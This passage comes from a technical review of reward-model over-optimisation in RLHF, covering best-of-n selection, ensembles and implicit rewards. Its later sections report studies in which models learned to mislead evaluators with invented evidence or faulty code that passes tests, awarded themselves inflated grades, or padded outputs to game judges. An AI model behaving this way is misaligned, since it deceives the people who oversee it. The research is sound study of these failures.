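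*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, a reply from 2026, objects to judging the reward model by its squared error, because multiplying every score by 10 changes that error but not which answer best-of-n returns. It instead measures how often the reward model misranks pairs of answers, and proves that best-of-n is optimal under that measure. A small error can still do harm. In the first example, the reward model misranks only the 2 per cent of pairs that contain exactly one flawed answer, yet best-of-100 returns a flawed answer most of the time.

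Equally accurate reward models can lead to different policies. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size, differing only in their random seeds. On a summarisation task, the largest models were all about 71 per cent accurate, with a spread of less than a percentage point. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of the same 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

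A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still be too uninformative to train on. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if the policy's likely answers all get similar scores. Their lower bound on training time scales as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold. A less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores can therefore produce a better policy in the same time.

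*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites evidence that a reward model's accuracy on human preferences predicts the result of RLHF better than the other benchmark measures examined. But a developer can't tell from a single accuracy figure which behaviours training will change, or by how much.

### Fresh feedback on current answers

The most direct fix is to collect new comparisons from the policy as it changes. In the first example, only about 20 of 1,000 pairs of reference answers contain one flawed and one sound answer. After training at β = 0.5, about 320 of 1,000 pairs do, so raters have many more chances to penalise the flaw. Such pairs disappear again if training continues until every answer is flawed, which is a reason to retrain the reward model before that point.

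Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of retraining, using a gold model instead of raters. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. Above a KL divergence of about 200, the first-round policy's average gold score fell below its starting level, while fourth-round policies that restarted from the reference policy stayed above that level. Keeping the comparisons from every round and restarting the policy each time gave the best results. Policies that had already over-optimised were hard to correct. Gains flattened after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

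In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested larger models on writing short stories and planning alignment experiments. A stronger model acted as the expert. Training directly on its scores improved the models, and Ye and Benton measured how much of that improvement a more efficient method could recover.

| What scores the answers | Short stories | Research plans |
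|---|---|---|
| A fixed weaker model | 8% | 39% |
| The weaker model, with a grading guide revised during training | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| The weaker model, retrained on fresh expert critiques | 80% to 100% | 100% |

The figures for the fixed model are too favourable, because Ye and Benton used the expert to decide when to stop training. When they retrained the reward model on the expert's scores without the written critiques, the language model over-optimised against it within 200 steps of each update. They ran each method only once or twice, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

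### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Developers can also train several reward models and use their disagreement as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five reward models score the flawed answers in the first example, and each gives them either 0 or 3. If β = 0.5 and the third method subtracts half the variance, the share of flawed answers after training is as follows.

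| Models that give the flaw 3 points | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 3% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Four of five | 55% | 1% | 23% |
| All five | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Taking the lowest score protects best when only one model is right, but it can also reject a good answer because one model underrates it.

Coste and colleagues used a gold model to label the comparisons and, in some tests, reversed 25 per cent of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30 per cent with clean labels and by up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. The two cautious rules prevented over-optimisation, but averaging the ensemble's scores did not when labels were noisy. To prevent over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single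 reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with comparisons from real people. On the summarisation task, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the reference policy 85.3 per cent of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble whose members shared their initial training raised this to 87.3 per cent, and one whose members had separate initial training to 90 per cent. But some faults remained. After training against an ensemble for helpfulness, about half of a model's answers were lists, compared with 8 per cent in the comparison data. Summaries also doubled in length.

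Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain why. As an ensemble grows, the resulting policy approaches the one the average reward model would produce, so independent errors cancel but shared errors remain. Ensembles also take extra memory and computing time, which motivated the search in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) for a way to estimate the uncertainty of a single reward model.

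Huang and colleagues' alternative to best-of-n limits how much it can favour answers that the reference policy rarely gives. They prove that, unlike best-of-n, it doesn't get worse as n grows. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while their method kept its gains. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, it avoids unfamiliar options, so it may also miss good answers that are rare under the reference policy.

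### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, developers can replace the learned reward model with a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs tests on code. Such a checker doesn't have to extrapolate from old comparisons as the policy changes. But it rewards only what it checks, and the language models in Hudson's experiment often cheated to pass coding tests. Many tasks have no such checker, including the stories and research plans in Ye and Benton's experiments.

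In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the original reward favoured the wrong behaviour on average, even for the largest model. A reward that took the correct answer into account reversed this, and larger models benefited more from the change. The best combination, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on clean data, still exploited the reward in 11.9 per cent of cases.

### Planners that search a learned world model

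A planner that uses a learned world model can have the same fault, and its parts match P and Q more closely. The world model predicts the state that each plan leads to, a reward model scores that state, and the search returns the plan with the highest score. This is best-of-n selection applied to plans. Suppose the reward model gives its highest scores to a kind of state that was absent from its training data, and one random plan in 10,000 leads to such a state. A search through 100,000 random plans will almost certainly find such a plan.

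A more accurate world model doesn't solve this problem, and a larger search makes it worse. If the world model is wrong too, the planner may choose a plan because the model predicts a state the plan can't reach. An ordinary search has no KL penalty to keep its plans close to familiar ones, so the designer has to add a similar limit or penalise states on which several reward models disagree. People can also rate the states the search selects and add those ratings to the training data. They can do this before the agent acts, as long as the predicted state shows what they need to judge.

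## When a language model and its reward model rank answers differently

After training against a reward model, a policy may still favour an answer that the reward model ranks lower. This can happen because training exploited an error in the reward model, training was too weak, the labels were noisy, or someone misread the policy's preference. If training has exploited an error, the reward model's score rises while an independent measure of quality stays flat or falls. A disagreement measured before this training can show only that the reward model has an error that training could exploit.

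### Two ways to read a ranking from a policy

A reward model ranks answers explicitly by scoring each one. A language model only gives each answer a probability, so the simplest way to get a ranking from it is to order the answers from most to least probable.

The alternative compares the policy π with the reference policy π_ref it started from. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

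r(y) = β · log [π\*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β · log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt. So if training has reached the optimum, the first term on the right, called the implicit reward, ranks those answers exactly as the reward model does. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this fact to avoid needing a separate reward model. It adjusts the policy until the implicit rewards fit people's comparisons.

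Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a common one and a better one, and β = 1.

| | Common answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 0 | 1 |
| Probability under the reference policy | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability after perfect training | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Implicit reward | −0.16 | 0.84 |

The trained policy is still more than three times as likely to write the common answer, so its probabilities rank the two answers in the opposite order from the reward model, even though nothing has gone wrong. Its implicit reward is 1 point higher for the better answer, the same difference as in the reward model. The better answer would become the more likely one only if β were below about 0.46.

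Suppose training goes wrong and raises the probability of the common answer from 0.90 to 0.92. The implicit rewards become 0.02 for the common answer and −0.22 for the better one, so the rankings by probability and by implicit reward both contradict the reward model.

Neither ranking measures what the policy knows, so a contradiction with the reward model is not yet a conflict between P and Q.

### How often trained models rank the preferred answer first

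Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often a language model gives the higher probability to whichever of two answers people preferred. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, they report that most of the preference-trained models they tested did so for fewer than 60 per cent of pairs. On one dataset, four of these models scored only 40 to 42 per cent. Length explains part of this, because longer answers have lower total probabilities and people usually prefer longer answers. Adjusting for length raised the four scores to 53 or 54 per cent.

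Perfect training would have done much better. If a share α of raters prefers answer y₁ to y₂, the ideal policy satisfies

π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · [α / (1 − α)]^(1/β)

With α = 0.75 and β = 0.1, training should multiply the odds for the preferred answer by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Chen and colleagues put the four models' ideal score, without the length adjustment, at 93 to 99 per cent for a typical β.

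They attribute the shortfall to DPO's loss, which for each pair depends on the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as this gap grows, even while the worse answer remains more probable. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference policy makes the worse answer e⁵⁰ times as probable, which can happen with long answers. The policy will rank that pair correctly only once its loss falls below 0.007, and developers usually stop training long before that. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model reached its lowest loss on held-out data, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the model originally ranked wrongly.

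This is weak training, and it doesn't show that the policy has exploited anything. Training for longer wouldn't obviously fix it. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose along with the rate at which an automatic judge preferred the model's answers. Later, that rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising, which looks more like over-optimisation.

### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar answers

Developers sometimes use a policy's implicit reward to label new answers. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), Lin, Seto and colleagues tested this reward against explicit reward models trained on the same comparisons. On familiar data, the explicit model was more accurate in only 52 per cent of experiments. On data from other sources, it was more accurate in over 90 per cent, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3 per cent on average and 7 per cent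 at most.

The choice of reward affected later training. A small model that had already been through DPO beat GPT-4's answers 10.1 per cent of the time. After two more rounds of training, it won 13.9 per cent of the time when an explicit reward model labelled the new answers and 11.1 per cent when the implicit reward did.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin et al., 2025) traces the difference to how each score depends on wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular words, and making one word more probable makes its alternatives, including its synonyms, less probable.

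To test this, they trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, using four handwritten versions of each. The explicit models were perfect on both the original wording and paraphrases. The implicit models were also perfect on the original wording, but were right on only 2 per cent of paraphrases. That is far worse than guessing, so training on the original wording had reversed their ranking of the paraphrases.

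The results on ordinary datasets are more mixed:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
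| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did worse than the explicit model when the wording changed, but as well or better when the subject changed. So a developer can't assume that the explicit model is right whenever the two disagree.

Some researchers had suggested that implicit rewards perform poorly because the same model must also learn to write good answers. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point in a network once and returning to the start. The implicit reward ranked the valid route above the invalid one in 99.3 per cent of unseen pairs, although the same model never produced a valid route. Multiplying a tiny probability by a constant can move a valid route ahead in the ranking while the model remains very unlikely to write it.

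### A reward model that misjudges the policy's answers

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, examined whether a reward model can judge the answers of the policy it is about to train. They used questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and built ten policies and ten reward models of increasing quality by varying the amount of training data. They ran RLHF on the pairings and found that improving either the policy or the reward model improved the result up to a point, then brought no further gain.

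To find out why, they gave 1,000 questions to their best policy and their fifth best. Experts in computer science chose the better answer in each pair without knowing which policy had written it, and the best reward model scored both. The reward model disagreed with the experts on about 40 per cent of pairs (the paper's abstract gives 35 per cent), where guessing would give 50. The same reward model could tell good answers from worse ones in the dataset, so the difficulty lay in the policies' answers, not the questions. Larger models didn't agree with people more often, with agreement at 60.5 per cent for models with 7 billion parameters and 60.4 per cent for models with 70 billion.

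Lu and colleagues compared the reward model with people and never read a ranking from either policy, though they describe the result as a discrepancy between the reward model and the policy. Both policies came from the stage before reinforcement learning, so their answers had not yet been optimised against the reward model, and the 40 per cent can't be the result of exploitation. Some of it is probably noise, since people also disagree with each other about answers of similar quality.

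The wrong scores still harmed training. Repeating RLHF without the questions on which the reward model and the people disagreed produced a significantly better model than using all the questions.

People can't check every question, so Lu and colleagues devised an automatic score called SEAM. For a prompt x with a known good answer y⁺, it takes a set B of worse answers and computes

SEAM(x) = Σ_{y∈B} π(y | x) · max{r(x, y) − r(x, y⁺), 0}

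A worse answer counts only if the reward model scores it above the good one, and it should count for more if the policy is likely to write it. Lu and colleagues tried three sources of worse answers, with 30 per question from each. Deliberately poor answers from GPT-4 worked best, followed by good answers to similar but different questions. Answers that software had altered to fool the reward model worked worst, because the policy would hardly ever write them.

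Removing the 20 per cent of questions with the worst scores improved RLHF by 4.5 per cent, while removing a random 20 per cent made no significant difference. Using the worst-scoring questions to generate extra training data for both models improved on standard augmentation by 4 per cent.

The score doesn't quite measure what its definition describes. To avoid penalising long answers, Lu and colleagues replace the probability with the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word). This average is negative, so the lowest scores now mark the worst questions. Suppose the reward model overrates one bad answer by 2 points on each of two questions, and the answers' average log probabilities are −1 and −3. The scores are −2 and −6, so the filter removes the second question first, even though the policy is less likely to write the bad answer there. A larger mistake by the reward model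 still lowers the score, as intended, which may be why the filter works.

SEAM also seems to depend less on the particular pair of models than its purpose suggests. The worst fifth of questions for different pairs overlapped by 64 to 72 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. Many of the questions it identifies may be hard for any of these reward models.

Later work supports the broader point that a reward model has to be updated as its policy changes. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025), a system generates its own problems and learns to solve them. When its reward model stayed fixed, the policy learned to exploit it. Training the reward model as well, on either real or self-generated data, greatly reduced this exploitation.

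### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

As Razin and colleagues proved in their paper on reward models as teachers, a reward model with closely spaced scores trains a policy slowly, however accurate its ranking is. Suppose a policy writes answer A with probability p and otherwise writes B. Training shifts the odds towards A at a rate proportional to

p · (1 − p) · (r(A) − r(B))

If one reward model scores the two answers 1 point apart and another scores them 0.1 apart in the same order, the policy initially learns ten times as slowly from the second. The speed also depends on the policy's probability p of writing A, through the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001. If the reward model scores A higher, a policy that often writes A will therefore learn from it far faster than a policy that almost never does.

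Razin and colleagues also tested how closely spaced scores affect a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They used a strong reward model to supply the "true" reward and trained other reward models on its labels. They also built one that ranked answers the same way as the strong model but with smaller differences between scores. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing them.

| Reward used for training | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Variance of scores |
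|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own answers | 66.0% | 0.63 |
| Learned from other models' answers | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| The true reward | 100% | 0.26 |
| The true ranking with compressed scores | 100% | 0.11 |

The compressed reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with a learned reward model even raised true quality more than training with the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of them designed to demonstrate the mechanism, so they are more useful for illustrating it than for predicting how other reward models would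 perform.

Progress under the compressed reward is slow but involves no exploitation, because that reward ranks answers perfectly. The learned rewards can be exploited, so with longer training, true quality levels off sooner under them and may fall. Razin and colleagues also tried four publicly available reward models on several policies, and the best choice varied with the policy. One had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise as much.

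*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) objects that ranking accuracy treats every departure from the true reward as harmful, although different errors affect training differently. For example, in the formula above, a reward model that underrates B speeds up the move towards A.

### Answers that persuade without being correct

A policy could also learn to exploit information its evaluators lack, which would be more worrying. Lang and colleagues' theory predicts this when evaluators see only part of what an agent does. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this behavior in an ordinary training pipeline.

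Researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. The story model's reward came from a reward model, either a general one or one trained for the task. The programming model was rewarded when its programs passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

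After training, evaluators' approval rose by 9.4 percentage points on story questions with the general reward model, by 6.0 points with the task-specific one, and by 14.3 points on programs, but correctness hardly changed. On story questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, evaluators' acceptance rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with the general reward model and from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with the task-specific one. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

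A later check of the code undermines the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models never saw the stories, so they could reward only arguments that sounded right. The policy saw only short extracts, about 86 to 88 per cent of which didn't contain enough information to settle the question. With a newer model, full stories for both the policy and the reward model, and room to reason before answering, the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, which increased from 49 to 72 per cent during training.

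The original story experiment therefore shows a policy exploiting a gap, but the set-up made the gap unusually wide. It doesn't show a policy finding the right answer and then arguing for the wrong one, because the policy usually had no way to find the right answer. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, and they retrained only the version with the general reward model. The programming result is weaker than it first appeared, because the pipeline also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Still, a reward for passing two easy tests omits most of what makes a program correct. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how much this experiment shows about standard practice.

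### Models that grade their own work

A policy that scores itself can get full marks without finding an error in a separate reward model. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) gives a short proof of the incentive to do so. Suppose a model always earns 1 per step by awarding itself full marks, and at most m < 1 per step by working honestly. If γ is the discount rate, full marks forever are worth 1/(1 − γ). One step of honest work followed by full marks forever is worth at most m + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by 1 − m. The model therefore does best by awarding itself full marks at every step, whatever it writes.

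Two models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, were trained on arithmetic, classifying film reviews and summarising news under three conditions. In the first, an external measure set the reward. In the second, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

When one of the models was rewarded according to the grades it gave its own summaries, it soon graded them at about 0.95, while their measured quality stayed at about 0.05. Under external rewards, quality was about 0.20. The average grade exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't. Inflating the grade earned no reward in the second case, so the 0.55 gap is not exploitation. Some of it may come from the quality measure, which counts words shared with a reference summary and so can give a decent summary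 a low score. Letting the grade set the reward added the other 0.37.

Inflation was much smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20. In arithmetic, the other model kept an accuracy of 0.75 but still inflated its grades. This setup resembles the cleaning robot's covered sensor more closely than ordinary RLHF does, because the policy controls the signal. But the experiment doesn't test whether the models could still identify their summaries as bad.

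The same thing can happen when a model judges its answers in a separate step. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on school mathematics using their own verdicts, without reference solutions and with their step-by-step reasoning suppressed. The share of answers that the models passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at 0.20. The wrong answers also fooled other companies' models, and a panel of three that all had to agree still accepted 55 per cent of them. Independent judges may therefore share the weakness that the training exploited.

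Other work gives examples of such exploitation. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), models trained on their own verification signal inserted meaningless character strings into stories. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that a model learning to simulate software environments could raise the score its judge gave it by adding praise for its own output. The model's developers based part of the reward on a rule-based check that the judge's biases couldn't affect.

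A small amount of such outside evidence may be enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), training on self-evaluation improved a model's reasoning at first. Much later, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the reasoning became formulaic and detached from the problem. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1 per cent of the prompts prevented the collapse.
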